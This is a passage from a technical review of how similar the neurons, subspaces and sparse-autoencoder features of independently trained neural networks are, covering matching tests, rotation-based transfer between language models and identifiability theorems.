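Two models can have the same kinds of neurons at the same depths even when few individual neurons have a close counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the output weights of neurons to see which next words each one makes more or less likely. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, trained from different seeds, neurons that promote a coherent set of words, such as years, became more common after the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that suppress such a set largely replaced them. Five Pythia models with 410 million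 to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless concluded that single neurons are not the right unit of analysis for most of what a network does. They used only small models because training several large ones from different seeds is expensive. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later applied the same measure, with the same threshold of 0.5, to another set of small models, following five copies of GPT-2 Small through training.

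### Do the axes themselves matter?

Excess correlation tests neurons one at a time, but Khosla and Williams devised a test for a whole layer. They took two trained image classifiers, rotated the activations of one by gradually larger amounts towards a random set of axes, and computed the soft matching correlation at each step. The score would fall as the rotation increased if the two networks had similar axes, but would not change systematically if the original axes were arbitrary.

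In the example from the previous section, a copy of Square has a one-to-one correlation of 1 with the original when their axes match. The correlation falls to 0.87 when the copy is rotated by 30 degrees, and to 0.71 when it is rotated by 45 degrees, which turns it into Diamond.

In the real networks, the score fell steadily in both early and late layers. It did so for two copies of the classifier ResNet20 that differed only in seed, for ResNet20 compared with VGG16, which has a different architecture, and for networks trained on different image datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Khosla and Williams suggest that the nonlinearity causes this by privileging the units' axes, as in the ReLU example of the previous section.

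A layer can have a privileged basis without sharing it with other networks. Training could favour the units' axes in every network and still assign different features to them each time. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Brown, Vyas and Bansal which found that networks "do not converge to a unique basis". This is compatible with the result of Khosla and Williams, who claim only that the axes align better than chance. A steady fall in the score could come from weak alignment across all units, or from a few units that match closely among many that don't. So an above-chance result for a whole layer doesn't conflict with the finding that just over 1% of GPT2-medium's neurons pass a strict threshold.

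### Matches across architectures and model sizes

Matching is most likely to succeed between networks that differ only in seed. Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher tried a harder case in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), with eight vision models that differ in architecture, training objective and data. Five of the models analyse images and three generate them. One of the generators produced 1,600 images, which the five other models then analysed. The procedure resized the activation maps of every pair of units to the same dimensions and correlated them over all images and positions.

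A pair counted as a match if each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours. Units from several models formed one group if they all matched the same unit in the generator, and a further step merged groups that responded to the same thing. Typically about 50 concepts remained, including object parts such as noses and hands, contours, shading and the colour red. In one test, the matches helped a search for the generator input that would best reproduce a given photograph. Requiring the search to reproduce the matching units' activations as well raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of reconstruction quality, from 13.99 to 15.42.

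This is good evidence that some units recur even across very different models. But 50 merged concepts cannot be compared with 1,253 individual neurons. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation, so two units can be each other's best match and still correlate poorly.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied the method to much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters in language and 5 billion in vision. They paired language models of similar size from different families (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5), ran about 10 million tokens through both, and kept only the neurons that were each other's best match.

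In both domains, the number of matching neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because the exponent is below 1, larger models have more matching neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. At an exponent of 0.6, the largest model would have about 10 times as many matching neurons as the smallest, and their share would be about a fifth as large. The same trend held for neurons that matched across three families.

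The neurons that match also become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important features each have a neuron that represents little else. Other features share neurons, which is called superposition, and this is a cause of poor matches because the combinations differ between networks.

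Dravid and colleagues repeated the count on untrained networks to check whether the matching procedure had produced the trend. They found few matches and no consistent growth with size. The trend also disappeared when they gave trained networks mismatched inputs. Both controls show that the matches depend on what the networks have learned, but not that they are specific to neurons, because the two layers in these controls no longer share a subspace either. Distinguishing shared neurons from a shared subspace requires a comparison with rotated neurons, like the one Gurnee and colleagues made.

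These counts are the closest available to a large-scale version of the GPT-2 experiment, but the models in each pair differ in family as well as seed. Both studies found that a smaller share of neurons matched in larger models, although Gurnee and colleagues compared only two sizes of GPT-2 and used a different criterion.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. For several years, many interpretability researchers had used sparse autoencoders because they thought each neuron responded to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. This paper was one of several in 2026 that challenged that view.

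In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they stand. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which presented the unit for cat faces and fronts of cars as evidence of mixing, but now thinks the field's best-known examples were misread. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these shares depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

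The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

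Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a question about a password cracker and on one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, although its inputs alone would make it seem to represent unrelated concepts.

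On 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues came from a single model. The reply covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many of its strongest neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

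The reply also offers a partial explanation for why neurons in expert models look so selective. Each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead of the router, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The reply also does not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, since a model may need many neurons per token even if each neuron has one clear function.

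### Readable neurons and recurring neurons

The main figures in this debate all describe neurons within a single model. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap estimated how well one can understand a model's neurons, and inneratom-ai measured each of the 23 models separately. Even if all these figures are right, they don't show whether a second training run would produce the same neurons, because none of them comes from matching neurons between independently trained models.

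Two networks can be completely readable and still have no matching units, as an invented example shows. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a vehicle. Half of the vehicles are cars and half are trucks, and half of each kind appear from the front and half from the side. Network E has one unit that switches on for cars and one for trucks. Network F has one unit for vehicles seen from the front and one for vehicles seen from the side. All four units are easy to describe, yet the correlation between any unit of E and any unit of F is only 0.47, below the threshold that Li and colleagues used.

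Cammarata's own results suggest that something like this happens when networks differ in size. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A one-to-one matching between a small and a large version could pair the general car neuron with only one of the specific ones, leaving the others without a good match.

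There is better evidence for the reverse link, that neurons which recur across models tend to be easy to interpret. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in several seeds were usually easy to interpret, and Dravid and colleagues found that matching neurons are more selective than the rest. Recurrence therefore helps researchers predict which neurons they will understand. But an interpretable neuron can still be unique to its model. The 1.3% from GPT2-medium and the 90% from Qwen3-32B can't be combined to estimate how many interpretable neurons recur, because they come from different models and measure different things.

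One work in the debate, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), does compare neurons between models. It compares each neuron of a finetuned model, one trained further for a narrower purpose, with the same neuron in the original to find neurons behind hidden behaviours that the extra training introduced. The neurons don't need to be matched first, because the finetuned model starts from the original's weights and keeps its neurons in the same order. Because the models share those starting weights, agreement between them is not evidence of universality.

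## Matching subspaces up to a rotation or a linear map

Li and colleagues concluded that their image classifiers shared low-dimensional subspaces, even though many units had no close partner in another network. In 2018 another team looked for shared subspaces in deeper image classifiers and found almost none. Each team compared networks that differed only in random seed, so the disagreement must come from the architectures or from what each team counted as a shared subspace.

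### Predicting one unit from a few

Li and colleagues tested for shared subspaces with a mapping layer, which predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the other network's units in the same layer and at the same image position. They trained it to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and increasing it reduces the number of units the map uses.

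The number of units a good map needs for each prediction indicates what the networks share. If one unit is enough, the networks share individual units. If a handful are needed, small groups of units span similar subspaces. If the whole layer is needed every time, the networks share only a large subspace, with no smaller groups that correspond.

In conv1, which has 96 units, a map that used an average of 4.7 units per prediction had an error of 0.235. In conv2, which has 256, a map that used an average of 2.5 units did nearly as well as one that used the whole layer. Li and colleagues also grouped units from both networks by how strongly they predicted each other. Most of the smallest groups in conv1 paired one unit from each network, and some larger ones joined four units from each.

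These small numbers are less impressive once one looks at the errors themselves:

| Layer | Error without penalty | Error with penalty 0.001 | Error with penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

Li and colleagues rescaled every unit to the same variance before fitting. The heaviest penalty leaves the map with almost no weights, and the error is then close to 0.5 in every layer, so 0.5 seems to be the error a map would get by ignoring the other network and predicting each unit's average. If so, the whole of conv1 explains about two thirds of the variance in the other network's conv1, and the map with 4.7 units explains about half. In conv2 the sparse map does nearly as well as the whole layer, but both explain little of the variance,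 about a fifth and a quarter respectively.

In the three upper layers, the unpenalised map explains 3% to 13% of the variance. Li and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from this, because the networks might differ there or the maps might have trained badly. In the conv5 row, adding a penalty lowered the error from 0.484 to 0.436, which gives some reason to suspect the maps. A fully trained map can't fit its training data better with a penalty than without one, so the unpenalised map had either not finished training or overfitted. The experiment's evidence for shared subspaces comes mainly from the first layer, with some from the second.

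### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

The mapping layer predicts one unit at a time. Canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method, looks for matching directions in both networks at once. For two activation tables X and Y, it works as follows:

1. Subtract each unit's average from its column.
2. Find the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁.
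3. Find the next most correlated pair among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already chosen. Repeat until the narrower layer has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations.

In symbols, with a and b as the two lists of weights,

ρᵢ = max over a and b of corr(Xa, Yb), where Xa and Yb are uncorrelated with all earlier choices.

The canonical correlations between two layers are all 1 when the layers span the same subspace. If two layers of ten units share three directions and are otherwise unrelated, three of the correlations are 1 and seven are 0, so the average is 0.3. This average doesn't depend on how much variance the three shared directions account for.

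Treating all directions equally is a drawback if many of a layer's directions carry little besides noise. To address this, *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first applies a singular value decomposition to each table, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by variance. It keeps the top directions that together account for 99% of the variance and runs canonical correlation on those. Raghu and colleagues used it to compare layers at different stages of training, and found that layers closer to the input settle into their final representations earlier.

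They describe SVCCA as invariant to affine transformations, meaning linear maps with a constant shift. The canonical correlation step is invariant in this way, but the first step selects directions by their variance. In Rectangle, the network from the example with two units and four inputs, the first unit carries just over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA would discard the second. Comparing Rectangle with Square would then give a perfect score based on a single direction.

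### A stricter test in deeper networks

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, set out to replace the methods of Li and colleagues, which they considered heuristic, with exact definitions. They treat a neuron's column of the activation table as a vector z. A group of neurons X in one network and a group Y in the other form an ε-approximate match if

distance from z_x to the span of Y ≤ ε × ‖z_x‖ for every neuron x in X, and

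distance from z_y to the span of X ≤ ε × ‖z_y‖ for every neuron y in Y.

The tolerance ε is at least 0 and less than 1. At 0, the two groups must span exactly the same subspace. At 0.5, a neuron passes if some weighted sum of the other group's neurons explains at least three quarters of the neuron's squared length.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so every pair of layers has one largest match, which Wang and colleagues call the maximum match. Their algorithm starts with all the neurons of both layers and removes any neuron that the other layer's remaining neurons can't reproduce within ε. Each removal shrinks the subspace available for reproducing the other layer's neurons, so some of those may now fail the same test. The algorithm repeats the test until every remaining neuron passes. The similarity of the two layers is the share of their neurons that remain.

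A simple match is a match that can't be built by combining smaller ones. Networks A and B from the photograph example have two simple matches, each pairing one unit from A with one from B. Networks A and C have only one, which contains both units of each network. Many small simple matches would mean that single neurons or small groups correspond, while a large simple match relates many neurons as a group and gives little information about any one of them.

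Wang and colleagues trained several VGG and ResNet image classifiers five times each, from different random seeds. In most convolutional layers the maximum match similarity was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input, where each filter has few parameters and the activations occupy a low-dimensional space. It was also sometimes high near the output, where accurate networks must produce similar results. But even these layers had few small simple matches. Wang and colleagues concluded that single neurons and small groups of neurons almost never learn similar representations.

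Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that two untrained networks also matched to some extent, which they attribute to drawing all the starting weights from the same distribution. A moderate similarity is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

### How the two tests reached opposite answers

An invented example with two small networks shows how much the result depends on the test. Each unit of the first network is a shared signal plus or minus a private one. The second network has the same shared signal but a different private one. The three signals are uncorrelated, and the shared signal has nine times the variance of either private signal. Different tests give these scores:

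| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 |
| Linear fit R² | 0.90 |
| Average canonical correlation | 0.50 |
| Maximum match similarity, ε = 0.35 | 1 |
| Maximum match similarity, ε = 0.30 | 0 |

Canonical correlation finds one shared direction and one unrelated direction and counts them equally. CKA and linear fit give more weight to the shared direction because it has more variance. The maximum match jumps from 1 to 0 because the unexplained part of every unit is about 0.32 times the unit's length, so at any given tolerance either every unit passes or none does. This kind of match also has to consist of whole neurons, and although the shared signal is a direction in both networks, no neuron in either network carries it alone.

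Differences in variance between neurons can widen the gap. Suppose two layers have 100 uncorrelated units each. Ten units, each with variance 100, are the same in both layers, and the other 90, each with variance 1, are unrelated. A linear fit explains 92% of the variance and CKA exceeds 0.99, but the maximum match similarity is 0.10 for any ε below 1. Wang and colleagues measure each neuron's error relative to the length of its own activation vector, so a low-variance neuron counts as much as a high-variance one.

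This equal weighting helps explain why subspace match can be near zero while variance-weighted scores are high, but it doesn't explain the disagreement with Li and colleagues, whose rescaling also gave every unit the same weight. The two studies differ more in how they define success. Li and colleagues tested whether a few units predict nearly as well as the whole layer, which can be true even if the whole layer predicts poorly. Wang and colleagues required every neuron in a match to be reproduced almost completely. A neuron with half of its variance unexplained, as was typical for the sparse map in conv1, would pass only if ε were about 0.7 or more.

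On this reading, the two sets of results largely agree. Both show more similarity near the input than in the middle of the network, and Li and colleagues also had poor fits from conv3 upwards. They differ on the early layers, where Li and colleagues found some partial correspondence between small groups of units and Wang and colleagues found little that met their standard.

Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace match is a poor measure of similarity. Johnson (2019) argues for the second explanation in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*. A function can usually be broken into steps in more than one way, so two networks can produce the same outputs from hidden layers that don't match. Johnson adds that the subspaces spanned by such layers may still be isomorphic, meaning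 an invertible linear map connects them, and that researchers should perhaps treat isomorphic representations as identical.

The first point is right, but it shows only that two networks can match poorly and still be equally accurate. It also has a limit at the last hidden layer, because a network's output scores are weighted sums of that layer's units plus constants. Two networks with the same scores must therefore share at least those directions. The appeal to isomorphism is much weaker, because any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic. A plane in which one network separates cats from cars is isomorphic to a plane in which another separates day from night. If isomorphism were enough for a match, almost any two layers of the same width would match, whatever they respond to.

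### Running one model on another's states

A more direct test is to give one network the other's activations and see whether it can use them. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi connected parts of different image classifiers through a trained linear layer, called a stitching layer. Li and colleagues likened their own mapping layer to it, and several groups returned to the method in 2021. Stitching shows that the later layers can use the transformed activations, but researchers often train the stitching layer to improve the combined network's task performance. The layer can then learn to produce inputs that make the second network succeed, even if they differ from the activations that network would have produced itself.

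Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, avoided this problem by fitting their map only to pairs of activations. They tested it on factual recall in language models. Normally, the recipient model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". They took a donor model's hidden state at the word "France", transformed it with the map, and substituted it for the recipient's state at "Germany". The transfer succeeded if the recipient's completion changed to "Paris".

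The map consists of a rotation R and a single scale s:

new state = μ_B + s × R × (z_A − μ_A), with s = ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖.

Here z_A is the donor's state, μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the donor and recipient, and Z_A and Z_B are the tables of their states after subtracting the averages. R is the Procrustes rotation, and s scales the donor's states to roughly the same spread as the recipient's. Cheng and colleagues computed R and s directly, without gradient descent, from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. They used a second set of facts to choose which layers to swap and a third to measure success, with no subject appearing in more than one set.

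The experiment covered 20 model pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. In the median pair, 41% of swaps produced the donor's answer (range 34% to 46%). Replacing the recipient's state with its own state for the other subject, which needs no map, worked 55% of the time. Random rotations, and rotations fitted to shuffled pairs, never exceeded 2.2%.

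The rotations were also consistent. Rotating from model A to B and then to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. When Cheng and colleagues reduced each model's states to their 256 highest-variance directions, the rotation kept a median of 74% of its accuracy. Much of what the recipient needs to identify the subject therefore lies in a subspace far smaller than the full hidden state.

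These results are much stronger evidence of a shared subspace than a correlation is, because the recipient's later layers act on the transferred state. But they can't show whether the models share neurons, because if the recipient's units were rotated, the fitted rotation would change to match and the results would be the same.

Much the same is true of dictionary features. The rotation maps every feature direction in the donor to a direction in the recipient, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the recipient might not find that direction. The test also covers only one kind of content, at one position in the sentence, in layers chosen because transfer worked well there.

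Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which could explain some of the agreement. *Plato's Key* doesn't separate this from other causes. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) comes closer by comparing models trained on different languages. It used a rotation fitted on translated sentences to transfer facts from an English model to French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese ones. Between 66% and 85% of the transfers moved the answer in the intended direction, compared with 76–98% within a single model. Between English and German, the same rotations also worked for six further kinds of fact without refitting. Because the rotation was fitted on translated sentence pairs, the experiment shows that the models' subspaces correspond, but not that the correspondence could be found without translations.

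### Is the best map a rotation?

If a linear map's freedom to stretch some directions more than others brought no improvement over a rotation, this would suggest that the models share angles as well as a subspace. Cheng and colleagues compared their map with several alternatives on the same 20 pairs:

| Alternative map | Better than the rotation | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
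| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Whitened rotation | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, did worse than the rotation in 11 pairs and better in only one. The second row suggests that this is mostly because its outputs are too small. Both the penalty and an imperfect fit pull predictions towards the average, which shrinks the transferred state. With its outputs rescaled, ridge regression did about as well as the rotation.

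The last row supports this explanation. Its map differs from the original only in scale, which is chosen to minimise the squared error. This scale is never larger than the one Cheng and colleagues used, and is smaller whenever the fit is imperfect. This change alone made transfer significantly worse in 13 pairs.

If a rotation does as well as a linear map, that also doesn't prove that the true relation is a rotation. For two models with 4,000 units in each hidden state, a linear map has 16 million weights, which is a lot to fit with fewer than 5,000 facts. A rotation has about half as many free parameters and can't shrink or stretch anything, so it may do well partly because it overfits less.

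Ridge regression did perform better in a different test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared how language models act on their hidden states. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in the hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. They measured how adding a transferred direction to the receiving model's hidden states changes the likelihood of 2,499 words, and correlated these changes with those produced by the receiving model's own direction.

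Over 56 pairings of models from different families, the rotation's average correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers, compared with 0.85 and 0.78 for ridge regression. The rotation's correlations were therefore about 92% as high as those of the best linear map. Murphy and Brostow set every transferred direction to the same length before adding it, so ridge regression could not score worse just because its vectors were too small. When they rescaled the axes according to each model's own variances before and after rotating, the correlations rose to 0.84 in the middle layers and 0.77 in the late layers, almost matching ridge regression. This suggests that the models mainly differ by a rotation and some stretching along particular axes.

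A rotation can come close to the best linear map even when neither works well. Murphy and Brostow also transferred directions between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. The rotation achieved 84–85% of the effect of ridge regression, but only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. We can learn something about the form of the shared part here by comparing the maps, but the shared part is small.

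### Why training might fix a representation up to a linear map

These experiments fitted their maps, while identifiability theorems address whether training forces such a map to exist. In 2021 Roeder and colleagues showed for a broad class of models that if two models have the same output distribution, and the data and outputs are varied enough, their final representations must be related by a linear map. This property is called linear identifiability.

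The argument is short for a language model. Let h(c) be the final vector that the model computes for a context c, with k units, and let w_v be the output vector for a word v. The model scores each word by the dot product of the two vectors and turns the scores into probabilities. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, write the scores of a perfectly trained model as

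⟨h(c), w_v⟩ = log p(v | c) + b(c),

where p(v | c) is the true probability of the word and b(c) is the same for all words in that context. Subtracting the score of one fixed reference word removes b(c). If W is the table of output vectors after subtracting the reference word's vector from each, two perfectly trained models must satisfy

W h(c) = W′ h′(c) for every context c.

If the rows of W and W′ each span all k dimensions, the equation's only solution for h′(c) is an invertible linear map of h(c). The map is the same for every context.

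Next-token training alone can't determine a representation h up to a rotation, because a matching change to the output vectors can cancel any invertible linear map of h, just as a change to an attention head's keys can cancel a change to its queries. Balestriero and LeCun therefore describe next-token representations as identified "at best up to an invertible linear map".

The result also requires the models' outputs to agree exactly. If the output vectors barely extend in some direction, two models can give nearly the same probabilities while their representations differ greatly in that direction. And the theorem covers only the final vector, so it doesn't guarantee a linear map between the earlier layers where Cheng and colleagues made their swaps.

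Murphy and Brostow offer a reason why rotations nevertheless do well in those layers. Before a transformer layer reads the residual stream, it normalises the vector, usually by dividing it by its length. Stretching the stream along one direction would change that length by a different factor for each input, and no fixed adjustment of the next weights could compensate. Only a rotation, with or without a uniform change of scale, leaves the computation intact, so the angles inside a model are a real property of how it works.

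But this applies to each model separately, so it doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. Also, when Murphy and Brostow replaced the usual normalisation in a small image classifier, the rotation did no worse relative to ridge regression. They suggest that models learn the same relations among concepts because they learn about the same world, but they leave tests of that idea to future work.

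### A theorem about rotations

In October 2026 Balestriero and LeCun proved that training can force agreement up to a rotation for some joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from positive pairs, such as two captions of one photograph. One term in the training objective pulls the vectors of a pair together, and a second keeps the network from giving every input the same vector.

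The theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. Each kind of data, such as images or text, represents every state in its own way, and different states never look the same. Separately trained networks then learn the same embedding (the same set of vectors for the states) up to one rotation each if three conditions hold:

- The positive pairs link the same world states with the same probabilities in every kind of data.
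- Each network reaches the exact minimum of its training objective.
- All solutions that reach the minimum are rotations of one another.

Under these conditions, the proof is short. Images and captions each correspond one-to-one with states, so every network is solving the same problem about states. That problem has only one solution up to rotation, so the networks' representations can differ only by a rotation.

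The third condition carries most of the weight. Balestriero and LeCun prove that it holds for JEPAs that minimise squared distance and keep their k output units uncorrelated and of equal variance, as long as the positive pairs satisfy a further requirement. Let π(z, z′) be the probability that a pair links states z and z′, and p(z) the probability of state z. The table

K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z) × p(z′))

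describes how strongly the pairs connect the states. Its eigenvectors are patterns across the states, and a high eigenvalue means that the members of a pair tend to have similar values in that pattern. The network learns the k patterns with the highest eigenvalues, leaving out the constant one. The solution is unique up to rotation if the k-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next.

Suppose an invented world has four equally likely scenes, two with a cat and two with a car. Each scene is paired with itself 60% of the time, with the other scene of the same object 30% of the time, and with each of the remaining two scenes 5% of the time. Apart from the constant pattern, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. The pattern with eigenvalue 0.8 separates cats from cars, so every network with one output unit learns that distinction, up to a change of sign.

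With two output units, the solution is no longer unique. One network may use its second unit to distinguish the two cat scenes, while another uses it to distinguish the two car scenes. Both reach the minimum, but no rotation turns one into the other. With three units, the networks can represent every difference among the four scenes, and their representations match again up to a rotation.

Balestriero and LeCun also bound the disagreement when the two kinds of data have different positive pairs. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the embeddings is at most

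(2√2 / δ) × the size of K₁ − K₂,

where δ is the gap between the k-th and the next eigenvalue of K₂, and size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. A small gap makes the bound weak, because slightly different pairs can then change which patterns the network learns. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound.

Xin Li's reply the following month, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), questioned whether the theorem applies to the cases that motivated it. It considers pairs whose members always show the same state, which is one possible reading of "two observations of one scene". Such pairs never link different states, so every eigenvalue of K is 1 and the objective favours no pattern over another. Two perfectly trained networks can then be as different as two unrelated ones,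 unless k is one less than the number of states, which gives the network room for every difference between states.

The objection doesn't make the theorem false. Its general form allows pairs that link different but related states, as in the example with cats and cars, and uniqueness can hold for such pairs. But applying the theorem requires knowing which states the pairs link and whether the eigenvalues have a gap. Xin Li also points out that captions violate the assumption that different states never look the same, because a caption describes only part of a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this limitation and say that none of their experiments exactly meets the theorem's conditions.

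In the experiments, trained networks are far from exact agreement. Balestriero and LeCun trained an image network and a text network separately on about 29,000 photographs and their captions, using different captions of the same photograph as positive pairs for the text network. They fitted one rotation between the two networks' representations on separate photographs, then used it to search 1,000 test captions for the one that matched each test image. The correct caption ranked first for 4.4% of the images, compared with 0.1% by chance.

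The agreement also varied across directions. After the best rotation, the correlation between the image and text embeddings was 0.70 along the text network's highest-variance direction and fell to about 0.1 by the 60th. The theory predicts this decline if large gaps separate the leading eigenvalues from the rest, but Balestriero and LeCun note that noise in the low-variance directions would produce the same decline.

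## Matching the features found by sparse dictionaries

Separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may pick out different directions in two models even when a rotation aligns the models' representations well. Whether they do depends on how each SAE learns its features, and the measured agreement depends on how researchers pair those features.

### How training selects directions

An SAE's encoder computes the feature strengths for a row of activations x, and its decoder rebuilds the row from them:

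fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, eᵢ lists its encoder weights, bᵢ is an offset, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and x̂ is the rebuilt row. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs of this form with two goals, accurate reconstruction and low total strength:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ(x), averaged over many tokens.

The number λ sets how much the second goal counts. The directions must have limited length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

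In network C from the photograph example, the cat has activations (4, −3). The cat direction (0.8, −0.6) alone can rebuild them with a strength of 5. A dictionary with directions aligned to individual units would need strengths of 4 and 3, a total of 7. If most inputs contain only a few concepts, the penalty therefore tends to favour directions that stand for whole concepts.

Many recent SAEs use a rule called TopK instead of the sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss mainly measures reconstruction error.

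### Three ways to compare features

Pairing by activation correlation applies the greedy matching of neurons to features, with strengths on the same text in place of neuron activations:

best correlation of feature i = max over j of corr(fᵢ, gⱼ),

where gⱼ is the strength of feature j in the second model. Several features can again share a partner. The method also requires both models to divide the text into the same tokens, or some way of aligning tokens that differ.

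Pairing by direction compares the vectors dᵢ, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. This works only if the coordinates mean the same thing in both dictionaries. Network B has the same units as network A in the opposite order, so the cat direction is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, while B's car direction is (1, 0). Pairing by cosine similarity would therefore match A's cat feature with B's car feature, with a similarity of 1.

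Features in two dictionaries for the same model can be matched by direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this for a one-layer language model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Dictionaries for other models can match much less closely when they are trained from different seeds.

A researcher can also avoid pairing features by training one dictionary on several models, so that feature 7 in one model is feature 7 in all of them. The researcher then has to determine how much of the agreement comes from training the dictionary jointly.

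### Transformer and Mamba features

Wang and colleagues used correlation to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information through the text in a running state. The two models were trained on the same text and share a tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens). Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. For each of Pythia's roughly 295,000 features, they searched Mamba's 590,000 for the one that correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

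The best correlation averaged 0.681. More than 55% of the features had a match with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. The average for the models' neurons was much lower, at 0.291. A random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity gave an average below 0.2, so the large number of candidates can't explain the result.

To interpret the 0.681, Wang and colleagues made two easier comparisons, between two training runs of Pythia and between two SAEs trained on the same copy of Pythia. They also repeated all three comparisons under other conditions:

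| Condition | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia runs | Two SAEs on one Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Dictionary twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Computer code as input | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

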